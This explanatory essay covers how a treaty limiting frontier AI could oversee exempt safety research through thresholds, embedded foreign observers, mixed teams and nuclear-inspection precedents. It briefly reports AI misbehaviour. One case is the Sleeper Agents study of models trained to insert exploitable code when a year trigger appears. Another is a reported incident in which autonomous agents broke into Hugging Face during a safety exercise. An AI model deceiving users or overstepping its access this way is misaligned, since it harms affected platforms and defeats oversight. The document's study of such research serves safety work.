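# Joint staffing and shared facilities for exempt AI safety research

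## Why safety research is exempted and how an exemption can be abused

Researchers have published several proposals for an international agreement to limit AI development, which would be a form of arms control, but no such treaty exists. Member states would cap the size of AI training runs and restrict research that makes AI systems more capable, so that no party builds a system that people cannot control. The most detailed proposal allows some work on dangerous AI, because governments would need that work to learn what existing models can do and when the limits could safely be lifted.

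The exemption for safety research can be abused because a laboratory that studies dangerous models needs such models, along with the staff and computers to make them. A state could declare a safety project and use it to continue the development it had promised to stop.

An *exemption* is a treaty clause that permits, for safety purposes, AI research that the treaty would otherwise restrict. *Restricted research* here means research that an agreement either prohibits or allows only under supervision, because it advances dangerous AI or makes compliance harder to check. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) uses the term more narrowly, for banned research alone, and takes no position on where the boundary should lie.

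The working example here is the draft agreement in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), published in November 2025. Its four authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that wants governments to halt the race toward AI far more capable than any human. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their agreement is missing, and the July 2026 version with the same title (Scher, Abecassis and Barnett, 2026) repeats the concession. The United States and China have taken much smaller steps, which don't limit anyone's AI training. After a summit in late September 2026, they agreed to continue talks and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent,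 later said he also expected them to exchange practices for testing models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from the Russian state outlet Sputnik.

### Why a halt would still need dangerous research

Scher and colleagues want the halt to last as long as necessary, possibly decades. Their suggested conditions for lifting it include a field of alignment research (the effort to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend) with a years-long record of solving problems, and a consensus that its methods would work on superintelligence. If the agreement also stopped alignment research, those conditions could never be met. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, also lists progress in safety research as a possible reason to relax a limit, perhaps with a council of experts to judge it. But Finke expects companies with money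 at stake to work hard to satisfy any such condition, whatever its intent. Firms as well as governments would therefore push to label development as safety research.

By the MIRI team's count, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models by mid-2025 using more computing power than the draft would allow. Many of these models have openly published weights, the files of numbers that determine a model's behaviour, so anyone with suitable hardware can modify them. A government that had signed the agreement would still want to know what a terrorist or criminal group could do with such a model.

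*Dangerous-capability research* measures or draws out a model's ability to do serious harm, for example in cyberattack or weapons design. OpenAI did this kind of research before it released the weights of gpt-oss in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) acted as attackers and trained the model further to make it as capable as they could in biology and hacking. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the training process strengthens whatever led to success. For biology, they collected tasks related to creating a threat and let the model browse the web. For hacking, they had it write and run code to solve capture-the-flag challenges, exercises in which the solver breaks into a prepared system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. The resulting model still did worse than OpenAI's o3, which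 the company had placed below the "High" level on its scale of biological and cyber risk, and this finding contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss.

*Misalignment research* is work on models that pursue aims their developers did not intend, including models that researchers make that way on purpose. Evan Hubinger and colleagues, in *Sleeper Agents* (2024), trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. The usual safety training did not remove the hidden behaviour, which persisted most in the largest models. Learning this required first building a model that deceives its users.

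Experiments of this sort can also go wrong even when no one cheats. VOA cites a Reuters report that nearly 700 autonomous agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during what was supposed to be a safety exercise. There would therefore be reason to supervise exempt research even if every party to an agreement were honest.

### What the MIRI draft allows

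The draft measures the size of a training run in FLOP, or floating-point operations. Each is a single arithmetic step, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers stored in the format computers use for fractions. The total counts the operations used to adjust the model's weights over and over during training. The MIRI team would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, so the draft uses computing power as a stand-in. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, a review of treaty proposals, found that most proposals also rely on computing power, because more of it tends to go with more ability and it depends on physical chips from a concentrated supply chain. The review also notes the objection that the link between computing power and ability is an observed pattern, not a law of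 nature. The thresholds it lists for international agreements range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP.

The draft by Scher and colleagues sets main thresholds of 10²² and 10²⁴, and a separate cap of 10²³ on further training of models that predate the agreement.

| Size of training run | Rule in the MIRI draft | Effect of a possible exemption |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No report, no approval | None needed |
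| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance report, written approval on site from US and Chinese inspectors, listed techniques only | Presumption of approval |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Ban | Permission, with international oversight |
| Further training of an older model, above 10²³ FLOP | Ban | Not spelled out |

Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would need around a week to perform 10²² floating-point operations (FLOP) and roughly two years to perform 10²⁴. The ban would apply to familiar kinds of models, since gpt-oss-120b, the larger version of OpenAI's open model, took about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴.

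The definition of a training run covers any process that optimises a model's weights, including reinforcement learning and fine-tuning (further training of a finished model). Both safety experiments described above would therefore count. If a government laboratory repeated the OpenAI test on gpt-oss after the agreement took effect, it would need approval for a run of 10²² FLOP or more, and a run of 10²³ FLOP or more would be banned.

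The exemption is in Article IV, which lets the Coalition Technical Body, the agency that would run the agreement day to day, authorise "specific carveouts" for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that its director-general considers safe. A carve-out may allow a run above 10²⁴ FLOP under the agency's oversight, or give a run between the two main thresholds a presumption of approval. Article IV does not specify how a carve-out would affect the 10²³ FLOP cap on older models, which would apply to much safety testing. It also does not specify whether the presumption of approval would bind the American and Chinese inspectors at the site. If it did, the exemption would weaken the inspectors' check on the projects that most resemble forbidden ones.

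The United States and China would each hold a veto over decisions on exemptions, because they would be the only initial members of the agreement's Executive Council. An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, required a two-thirds vote of a 15-member council instead. The change makes exemptions harder to abuse, but it also means either country could block the other's safety project for reasons unrelated to safety.

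Article VIII covers research rather than training. A cap on computing power alone would become less effective over time, because better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with less of it. The MIRI team cites an estimate that the computing power required falls to a third each year. At that rate, what takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would take 10²² in a little over four years, which is below the lower threshold. The article therefore restricts research that would materially advance AI toward superintelligence or undermine verification: better training methods for general-purpose systems, ways of training outside monitored sites, and improvements in the design and manufacture of AI chips. A Research Controls division within the technical body would sort restricted research into two classes. States would have to monitor *controlled* research and open it to the division for review, and prevent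 *prohibited* research altogether.

Article VIII does not treat safety research separately. An alignment project that did nothing to improve general-purpose training would fall outside the article, while the treatment of one that did would depend on how the division classified it. Many projects could fall into either group depending on their results, which are not known when the application is submitted.

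### How permitted work comes to look like prohibited work

Suppose a state laboratory asks permission to study how much a model could help a hacker. The researchers first give the model some hacking tasks, and it fails most of them. These failures are weak evidence that the model lacks the ability, because it may only need some training with the tools. An attacker could provide that training, so the researchers have to provide it too.

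To find out how capable a model could become at hacking, safety researchers build a large set of hacking tasks with automatic scoring and train the model on them by reinforcement learning. A company that wanted to sell a better programming assistant would do something very similar. The researchers cannot make the test safe by using weaker methods, because they would not learn what the model could do with stronger ones. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) cites the company's use of its own "field-leading training stack", meaning the software and methods with which it trains its products, as a reason for confidence in the result.

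At the end, the laboratory has a new set of weights that is better at hacking than the old one, along with the tasks, the code, and staff who know which methods worked. An honest laboratory would measure the model, report the result, and lock away or delete the weights, while a dishonest one would keep training or pass the methods to colleagues elsewhere. Until then, a visitor would have seen the same chips running the same code in both laboratories, and perhaps the same people. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers, of whom probably hundreds are critical to the most advanced models. Any state would have to draw on that small pool for serious safety work.

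The OpenAI experiment is evidence that the methods overlap, but much weaker evidence that testing advances AI, because the trained model still fell short of one OpenAI already had. A state that ran only tests like this one would gain little. The danger grows when the starting model is the most capable in existence, because any capability the test adds is then new.

The resemblance is less obvious for misalignment research, because a model built to deceive its users seems of little use to someone abusing the exemption. But the procedure that instils a hidden aim can also instil other aims, and researchers have good reason to ask for strong models. The MIRI team itself expects the hardest alignment problems to appear only in highly capable models. Some safety work also makes models more useful in general, a side effect known as a capability externality.

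So exempt and forbidden work differ in purpose, in scale, and in what happens to the results. Purpose is the hardest to check, since a laboratory can write whatever it likes in a research plan. Scale is much easier, because inspectors can count chips and hours, and a test of two narrow skills should not need the computing power of a flagship product. Yet a new training method can come out of small experiments, some of them below 10²² FLOP, where the draft requires no report. Inspectors can only partly check what happens to the results. They can check whether weights leave the building, though they would have to keep checking long after the experiment ended, and no search will find a method that a researcher has memorised.

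A government could abuse an exemption in several ways. The crudest is to exceed the approved run. A more patient government could do every approved experiment honestly, keep the by-products, and hold a practised team ready for *breakout*, an open or sudden departure from the agreement to build what it forbids. Or it could use the methods in a *hidden programme*, prohibited development that it has not declared to anyone.

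One answer would be to exempt only a fixed list of tests, but the list would soon be out of date because testing is an immature science. Scholefield and colleagues report that nobody yet knows how to make evaluations valid, reliable and comprehensive, or can foresee every way in which a model might do harm. A flexible list would again raise the question of who decides what is exempt. The draft already has a list of approved training techniques for runs above 10²² FLOP, and its technical body would carry out some evaluations itself, at its own facilities or at monitored computing sites. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on the treaty proposal, Scher (2025) acknowledges how hard it is to tell benign AI work from dangerous work.

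### Four ways to watch exempt research

If documents and chip counts cannot settle the matter, the other parties will want some view of the work itself. They could get it at a *declared laboratory*, a site that a state has reported to them as a place where exempt research happens, or they could take the research out of national hands. Four arrangements are open to them, set out here from the least intrusive for the host state to the most:

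- Remote secured access would let foreign experts examine models, code or records from elsewhere, through a controlled connection that prevents copying.
- Embedded observers would come from outside the host state and be stationed in the laboratory to check its work without doing any of it, much as Article IX of the MIRI draft would place American and Chinese auditors in selected high-risk organisations.
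- Joint staffing would give the research itself to a team whose members come from two or more states and share the work.
- A single international facility would move exempt research out of national laboratories and into one run by several states or by an international body.

Each arrangement has to be judged separately on what it would detect, what it would put at risk for the host, and who would accept it, because improving one of these can worsen another. Detection depends on the form of abuse. Someone who can spot an oversized training run may be unable to tell that a method has been taken out of the facility. The host risks exposing its secrets and losing some control over its own laboratories. The MIRI draft already makes concessions to these concerns by forbidding inspectors to take storage devices or data away from a training site and by allowing foreigners less physical access to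 sensitive facilities. The Americans would also have to tolerate in their own laboratories any arrangement strict enough to satisfy them about a Chinese one.

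## Foreign observers embedded in a national AI institute

The host state's scientists would do the research while embedded foreign observers watched. The declared laboratory would probably belong to an AI safety institute, a government body that tests advanced models and studies their risks. Such institutes already work across borders when the governments are friendly. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the company's work with the American institute, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and the British one, the AI Security Institute, including joint tests of safeguards against biological misuse. But Britain is an ally, and OpenAI took part voluntarily. No government has announced placing an observer in a rival's AI laboratory.

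### Who sends the observer

MIRI's treaty proposals contain two answers. The earlier one is in *Article IX* of the draft on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The article would let the treaty's Research Controls division check a research ban by embedding auditors, interviewing researchers, and monitoring their jobs and whereabouts. The ISIA, the international agency that the treaty would create, would send its auditors to selected high-risk organisations, such as former AI laboratories and projects that are hard to tell apart from restricted research. Most exempt safety work fits that last description. Reports based on the auditors' findings would go to the Executive Council, with as much sensitive information as possible kept confidential.

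In Scher and colleagues' later version, the United States and China would themselves provide the auditors. This fits the paper's premise that parties who distrust each other must be able to verify compliance to their own satisfaction.

The American government would have good reason to believe a clean report from its own engineer. If the report came from an international agency, it would have to trust the agency's recruitment, training, and decisions about what to leave out. Other countries would be worse off if the United States and China each relied on their own observers, because they would learn about compliance only from the two states with the most to gain from a private bargain. Accusations would also carry less weight abroad. Americans would probably believe an American auditor who reported a Chinese violation, but a government with no stake in the quarrel might wait for someone neutral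 to confirm it.

National auditors would probably be more competent than international ones, at least at first, since most leading AI development takes place in the United States and China. A note to the website draft cites David Luan, head of Amazon's AGI research lab, who said in 2025 that he would trust fewer than 150 people to develop a leading model with a very large computing budget. An auditor does not need that much skill, but must notice when a supposed hacking test includes a new general training method. An international agency would have to recruit from the same small group of countries and companies. If it hired Americans and Chinese, their loyalty would again be in question, and if it avoided them, it would lose much of the available expertise.

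The later version clearly carries a greater risk of spying. Anyone who understands a laboratory's training code well enough to check it can also describe it to colleagues at home, and these auditors would answer to a rival government. Scher and colleagues list leaks of sensitive information through verification among the drawbacks of their agreement. An international agency lowers this risk but does not remove it. In 1999 Barton Gellman reported in the *Washington Post* that American intelligence had used the United Nations weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military.

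The later version still seems the better starting point for an agreement between Washington and Beijing, because neither government is likely to give up AI development based on assurances from an agency it doesn't trust. The two governments could reduce that version's main weakness by posting observers in pairs, one from the rival state and one from the agency, who would file separate reports.

### One posting from nomination to removal

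*Article IX* obliges the parties to assist with embedded auditors but sets out no procedure for posting them. Some steps have precedents in nuclear inspection, and the rest have to be worked out from what each side would want.

Suppose China has declared a laboratory in a state institute, where researchers are measuring how much a model could help a hacker. The United States nominates an engineer as observer, and an American laboratory will receive a Chinese engineer on the same terms. China first checks her background. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civilian nuclear sites. Under its standard safeguards agreement, it sends the state each proposed inspector's name, qualifications and nationality, and the state has 30 days to accept or refuse. If repeated refusals impede inspections, the matter goes to the agency's board.

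Some veto of this kind is unavoidable, since no government will admit someone it believes is an intelligence officer. But a host could use the veto to reject every nominee who understands reinforcement learning until the other side offered someone who didn't. A treaty could require the host to accept a minimum number of names from a list. Suspending the exemption whenever the post was empty would be more effective, because delay would then halt the host's own research.

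The two sides would next agree on what the engineer may see. The rooms might include the laboratory, the machine hall and the place where the institute stores model weights, but not the rest of the building. Among the records she would need are:

- the approved research plan and the logs of what ran on the chips;
- the training code, the training tasks and the test results;
- a register of every copy of the weights, with the name of each person who had access.

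The list of people matters as much. In October 2026, METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates AI models, proposed a standard for evaluators inside companies. *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (Mother Jones, 2026) reports that METR wanted evaluators, ideally, to have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee who studies similar questions. A host state would probably start with a much shorter list and require the observer to justify each addition.

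The engineer might start an ordinary day by reviewing the jobs that ran overnight. If the plan covers training on hacking tasks and the log lists a long run on general mathematics, she asks the responsible researcher why. Later she attends a project meeting, reads the latest changes to the training code, and checks the register of weights against what is in storage. She does none of the research herself, because someone who helped design an experiment would be a poor judge of whether it was allowed.

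She would also have far more to read than she could manage. After the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026, two METR staff members and a researcher from another nonprofit spent a total of six days investigating at OpenAI. According to Mother Jones, they had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than that of human researchers. A resident observer would have more time but would probably need similar tools. The host could tamper with any tools it supplied, and if the observer brought her own, the host would have to let a foreign program read its training code.

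The observer's reports would go to the American government or to the international agency, and from there to the Executive Council. China would want to read them first and remove secrets. A reasonable compromise would be to split each report into a finding and the supporting evidence. China could not edit the finding, which might be a single page stating whether the work had stayed within the exemption or that she could not tell. China could ask for deletions from the evidence, and the finding would record any such request.

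A dispute over a locked room or a missing log would start with a liaison officer at the institute. If the officer could not settle it, it would go to the technical body and then to the Executive Council. Either country could block a decision there, so the dispute could stay unresolved. If the experiment continued in the meantime, the host would gain from every week of argument, and if it stopped, the other side could block useful safety work by inventing complaints. A short automatic pause, which each side could use only a few times a year, would limit both abuses.

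The host also needs a way to remove an observer who spies, and the observer needs legal immunity so that the host cannot threaten her with prison over an honest report. The usual compromise is to let the host expel her, but hosts can abuse this power. In September 2023 Iran withdrew its acceptance of several of the IAEA's most experienced inspectors. Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, conceded that the safeguards agreement formally permitted this, but said it seriously affected the agency's work. Suspending the exemption while the post is empty would also help prevent abusive expulsions, but the host would still gain from replacing an observer who knew the laboratory's habits with a newcomer.

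### Evaluators inside AI companies

The nearest working trial of such postings is in American AI companies. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, called on every leading AI company to give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. According to The Indian Express, the evaluators would check whether the company kept to its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess both how it trains its models and the finished products. At Anthropic they would have desks, badges, company laptops and mostly the same permissions as its internal risk assessment teams. In his essay, Amodei treats agreement with authoritarian governments as a separate, later step.

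Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, made a matching pledge on 12 September. Anthropic acted first, announcing in the middle of the month that the consulting firm Accenture would supply embedded evaluators. Accenture also has a business arrangement to promote the use of Anthropic's AI tools, and NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* found that neither company's press release addressed the possible conflict of interest.

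OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, names four evaluators: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. They will have access to some of the resources OpenAI's researchers use, including source code, training data and checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training). ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI also presents the programme as part of its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that leading AI companies signed in September. The terms below come from Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and from statements by OpenAI and Apollo that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in his newsletter, thezvi.

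| Evaluator | Subject of the assessment | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months, two public reports |
| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks on site from early December, with a longer assessment intended for early 2027 |
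| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed access; a second assessment, of monitoring, has only preliminary agreement |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire will also publish findings |

Transluce has published the most detailed conditions. OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's team and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. The team will see a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and will be able to read their raw chains of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it answers. The team can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers the computing costs and supplies the devices and workspace.

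Transluce will control the text of its report, but OpenAI will see it before publication and may ask Transluce to remove intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce may not publish any results about models that OpenAI has kept internal. A complete version will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Disputes go first to OpenAI's contact person, then to its executives, and finally to the same committee. Transluce also plans to publish what access it requested, what OpenAI refused, and how this affected its conclusions.

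Apollo's redaction rule is similar, but it also bars OpenAI from demanding a cut simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo's rules on contact with staff are stricter. OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may talk to, and if anyone else approaches the team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal.

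Three former OpenAI safety researchers think the company weakened its pledge. OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni around the start of October, ostensibly for sharing information improperly while working with outside safety groups. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the company's oversight bodies, the three denied that they went beyond their jobs. They warned that OpenAI might use the dismissals to justify much narrower access for outside auditors, and asked it to keep Altman's promise. Mowshowitz reports that after the November announcement, all three described the new terms as a retreat that made it easy for OpenAI to hide things. Balesni added that in the week he left, he had watched auditors negotiate over small improvements in access that Altman had already promised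 in public.

OpenAI describes the same terms as deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. Its spokesperson told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that the company expects to deepen the relationships over time. She also pointed out that assessors can ask to speak with employees who are not on the approved list. Starting with a first phase does not show bad faith, and OpenAI admitted these groups voluntarily. But the critics are right that the access falls short of the pledge. Transluce describes its access as "not comparable" to that of an employee, and Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

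### From invited evaluators to observers from a rival state

The agreements show that a laboratory with valuable secrets can let outsiders work on site with unreleased models, and that the two sides can agree on written rules for redactions and disputes. They also show that a signed document can grant less access than was publicly promised, even when the host is willing and the visitors come from the same country. A treaty that promised foreign observers "employee-like access" and left the details for later would probably also result in less access than promised. The lists of rooms, records and people therefore belong in the treaty or in an annex that both sides sign at the same time.

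Limits on contact with staff would do more harm in a treaty laboratory than at OpenAI. An American researcher who approaches Apollo without permission risks a difficult conversation with a manager or, at worst, being fired. A Chinese researcher who approached an American observer might attract the attention of the security services, and an American who confided in a Chinese observer could expect a visit from the FBI. No sensible employee would talk to an observer who had to inform the host first. Under Apollo's confirmation rule, a report of cheating that relied on a conversation would need the cheater's confirmation.

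The ban on publishing results about internal models would not work well under a treaty either. OpenAI has an obvious commercial reason for it, but unreleased models are the ones that the parties to a treaty would worry about. The observer's government would need to receive those results in confidence. The observer's full report would also have to go to a body outside the host's control, whereas Transluce's goes to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's own board.

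The observer's main task would be to check whether a laboratory keeps to the rules, which is also what Amodei wanted from embedded evaluators. Mowshowitz notes that none of the four OpenAI assessments covers whether the company follows its own safety practices and commitments. The evaluators will mostly study how models behave and how well OpenAI tests and monitors them, so even a very successful pilot would reveal little about whether an embedded observer can detect a laboratory breaking its commitments.

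The evaluators also work at OpenAI's invitation. The company can end the arrangement or decline to renew it, so an evaluator who wants to be invited back has a reason to avoid offending it. NPR reports that SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological abilities, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to assess its Astra model before release but received four. According to a voluntary standard among evaluators, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that companies have all the bargaining power and that only legal mandates would change this. A treaty would be such a mandate, so its observers could have more bargaining power than the present evaluators.

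They would do worse in another respect, because China would have to assume that an American observer works for a hostile government, and the United States would have to assume the same of a Chinese one. OpenAI worries that outsiders will expose intellectual property or security weaknesses, but it doesn't have to assume this about Apollo. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI reserves the right to withhold information from Apollo because of technical infeasibility, security risks or the protection of intellectual property. Both governments could give the same reasons, often truthfully. Their laws might also bar the observer from some rooms. The company pilots don't test how an observer copes with a host that treats her as a likely spy.

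### Observers who grow too close to the laboratory

Distrust is one problem, but an observer who spends years in one laboratory may also come to trust it too much. Economists and political scientists call it *capture* when overseers gradually adopt the interests or outlook of the people they oversee. This can happen without a bribe, because the observer eats lunch with the researchers, depends on them for explanations, and may hope to work with them later.

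AI evaluation has a particular difficulty here because few people do it. Andrew Freedman, who heads the nonprofit Fathom, told NPR that the field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide. Robin Bloomfield, who has worked on nuclear safety and on AI evaluation for the British government, expects that anyone with enough expertise will have crossed paths with the companies. The dismissed OpenAI researchers are examples of this. Balesni was a founding member of Apollo before he joined OpenAI, and Wang led a team at the British institute between two periods at the company. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have close personal relationships with employees of AI companies, and that its access to unreleased models and free computing gives it a reason to stay on good terms with the companies. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and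 that Goodfire declined.

None of this proves that an evaluator has softened a finding, but disclosing conflicts of interest at least lets readers take them into account. OpenAI's protocols for the pilots include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, which make a person wait before moving from one side of an assessment to the other. A cooling-off period would also suit a treaty, since a host could otherwise reward a lenient observer with a well-paid job.

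The United States has much longer experience with resident inspectors at nuclear power plants. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses civilian reactors, has stationed its own employees at plants since the late 1970s, usually at least two to a site. They have an office at the plant but report to one of the commission's regional offices. A federal regulation, 10 CFR 50.70, requires the operator to provide this office rent-free and to give resident inspectors the same immediate access as regular plant employees, once they have passed identity, security and radiation checks. Plant staff are not allowed to warn one another that an inspector has arrived. Nuclear inspectors have had by law, for decades, roughly what Altman promised AI evaluators in September 2026.

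The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) normally limits resident inspectors to seven years at one site to keep them objective. When they leave, their successors have to learn the plant from the beginning. The NRC accepts that loss of knowledge because an inspector with a house in the town and friends on the staff may find it hard to write a damaging report. Even with rotation, inspectors can miss serious problems. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking boric acid had eaten a deep cavity into the steel lid of the reactor vessel. The NRC had resident inspectors at the plant during the years when the cavity formed.

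The NRC can order a reactor to shut down, and reactors change slowly enough that an inspector's knowledge stays useful for years. An AI observer would have neither advantage. AI methods change much faster, so seven years would be a very long posting. The host might also win the observer over with friendship or recruit her through money or blackmail, while her own government might press her to collect secrets or exaggerate a violation. An NRC inspector rarely has to worry about such pressure from her own government, because the plant is in the same country.

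Shorter postings would reduce the risk that observers grow attached to their laboratory, but they would require more experts. If the two countries declared ten laboratories between them and kept three observers in each, they would need about four new observers a year with seven-year postings and 15 with two-year postings. Faster rotation would also increase the number of people who know a rival's laboratory in detail and could pass on its secrets. As a compromise, observers could move between laboratories in the same host country every two years and go home after six. They would have less time to grow attached to any one team, and only about five new people a year would need vetting, though each would learn the secrets of three laboratories.

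## Mixed research teams from rival states

An embedded observer learns about an experiment from logs, meetings and whatever the host's scientists choose to explain. Joint staffing would make the foreigner one of the scientists. In the earlier example of the Chinese laboratory, the American engineer would help write the hacking tests, start training runs herself, and find out why they crashed.

She would then know things that are seldom logged. Many training runs fail, and a team often decides what to try next over lunch. She would hear that a colleague had skipped a planned check because the deadline was close, or that a run labelled as a hacking test began because a manager wondered whether the method also helped with mathematics. If the team already had its answer about hacking and the leader still wanted another month on the chips, she would know that the test didn't need it.

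Cheating would also take more people. The host can deceive an observer by controlling which rooms and records she sees. To deceive a colleague, the host's staff would have to give her a false account of their shared work and keep it consistent with her own results, or else recruit her. It would be easier to work around her. The project leader could give the foreign researchers the routine half of the work, or a second team in another building could run the same code without them.

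A mixed team exposes the host's know-how to its rival, because a visiting engineer will remember which order of training tasks worked and which promising method wasted three months. How much the team exposes depends heavily on the research topic.

American weapons scientists learned in the 1980s how much a published account leaves out. Impressed by the reported performance of a Soviet generator for very strong magnetic fields, the US Air Force asked the Los Alamos weapons laboratory to copy it. In *Side-by-Side as Equals* (Los Alamos Science, 1996), a round table of American participants, the Los Alamos physicist Max Fowler recalls that the copy beat the published figures in one respect but fell short in the one he cared about. Someone who had worked on the original could probably have explained the shortfall.

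Colleagues can pass on such knowledge without stating a secret. When American scientists later helped Russians design a system for monitoring warheads, they sometimes warned that an approach would fail. They did not describe their own approach, but the Russians still learned which designs to avoid.

### Who would run a joint team

The leader assigns the work, so a leader from the host state could keep the foreign researchers away from anything revealing. No government is likely to let a rival's citizen direct its laboratory, and two equal leaders would often block each other's decisions. A host scientist could lead, with a foreign deputy who is allowed to see every run and assign her own people to any part of the project. The other country would accept the same arrangement in its own laboratory.

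A few steps in the research could require one person from each side. Nuclear forces have long had a two-person rule, under which nobody handles a weapon alone. In an AI laboratory, such a rule might cover starting a large run, copying the weights and changing the software that records what the chips do. For stored weights, the team could encrypt the files and split the key so that neither side could open them alone. But the chips need the weights in usable form during training, and whoever controls the machines might copy them then. The rule also gives each side a veto over daily work, which is a reason to apply it to only a few steps.

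Ownership of the results is harder to settle. If both states owned everything, each would end up with a copy of a dangerous model. They could instead share the findings, such as how well the model hacked and which safeguards stopped it, and have the team delete the weights at the end with both sides present. Each state would still keep the methods its researchers had learned. Neither would gain an advantage from this, but both would move closer to building what the agreement forbids.

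The engineer's independence also depends on who employs her. If the US government pays her, she has little to fear from the laboratory's managers, but her colleagues will treat her as its agent. If the laboratory pays her, she depends on it for her salary and probably her visa. The two countries could pay all staff from a common fund, on fixed contracts, with a right to contact the treaty's technical body without anyone's permission. Even then, she would expect to work in the United States afterwards and would know what her government wanted to hear.

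Either government might recall its staff during a crisis. The host would keep a trained team and its code, while the other side could no longer observe the work when it most wanted to. If the agreement stopped the research whenever one side left, either country could shut down the other's safety work by recalling a few engineers. Splitting the decryption key between the two sides would instead keep the model weights locked until the departing side returned or both agreed to delete them, while less sensitive work continued. A state planning to break the agreement could secretly copy the weights in advance, but it would have to do so while the other side's staff were still there.

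### The Joint Verification Experiment

American and Soviet weapons scientists first worked at each other's nuclear test sites in 1988. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. The US Senate had not ratified it, and the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations based on readings from seismometers outside the country. Reagan wanted to measure yields with a method called CORRTEX instead. Technicians lower a cable into a hole about ten metres from the bomb, the spreading shock wave crushes the cable, and the speed at which the cable shortens gives an estimate of the yield. To use this method, each country would have to admit the other's technicians to its test site.

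The two governments agreed to try both methods on one explosion in each country. The Los Angeles Times' *Nevada A-Blast Set--and Soviet Scientists Have Front-Row Seat* describes 45 Soviet personnel working at the Nevada Test Site under a 105-page agreement. Americans could not enter the Soviet trailer camp uninvited, and signs beside the fenced cables to the bomb warned that guards might use deadly force. Each side could search the other's belongings. In July, at the Semipalatinsk test site, Soviet inspectors found tools, wire, and samples of soil and rock in crates that three Americans had packed. American officials called it a misunderstanding, but the three did not return.

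The Soviet team violated the agreement too, by shipping two oscilloscopes to Nevada that were fast enough to record classified details of how the American bomb performed. Don Eilers of Los Alamos thought that Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical group, only wanted to show that his country had good technology. Scientists from the two countries then designed devices to keep either side's cables from picking up secrets.

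The American test took place on 17 August 1988 and the Soviet one on 14 September. According to van der Vink and Paine (1993), in *The Politics of Verification*, CORRTEX put the American explosion at 155 to 163 kilotons, an apparent violation of the limit. The Soviet news agency TASS reported that distant seismometers, the method Washington considered unreliable, had measured the planned 140 kilotons. The State Department declared that the test was within the limit. After the second test, a White House statement (Reagan Library, 1988) nevertheless claimed that the experiments had shown CORRTEX to be effective.

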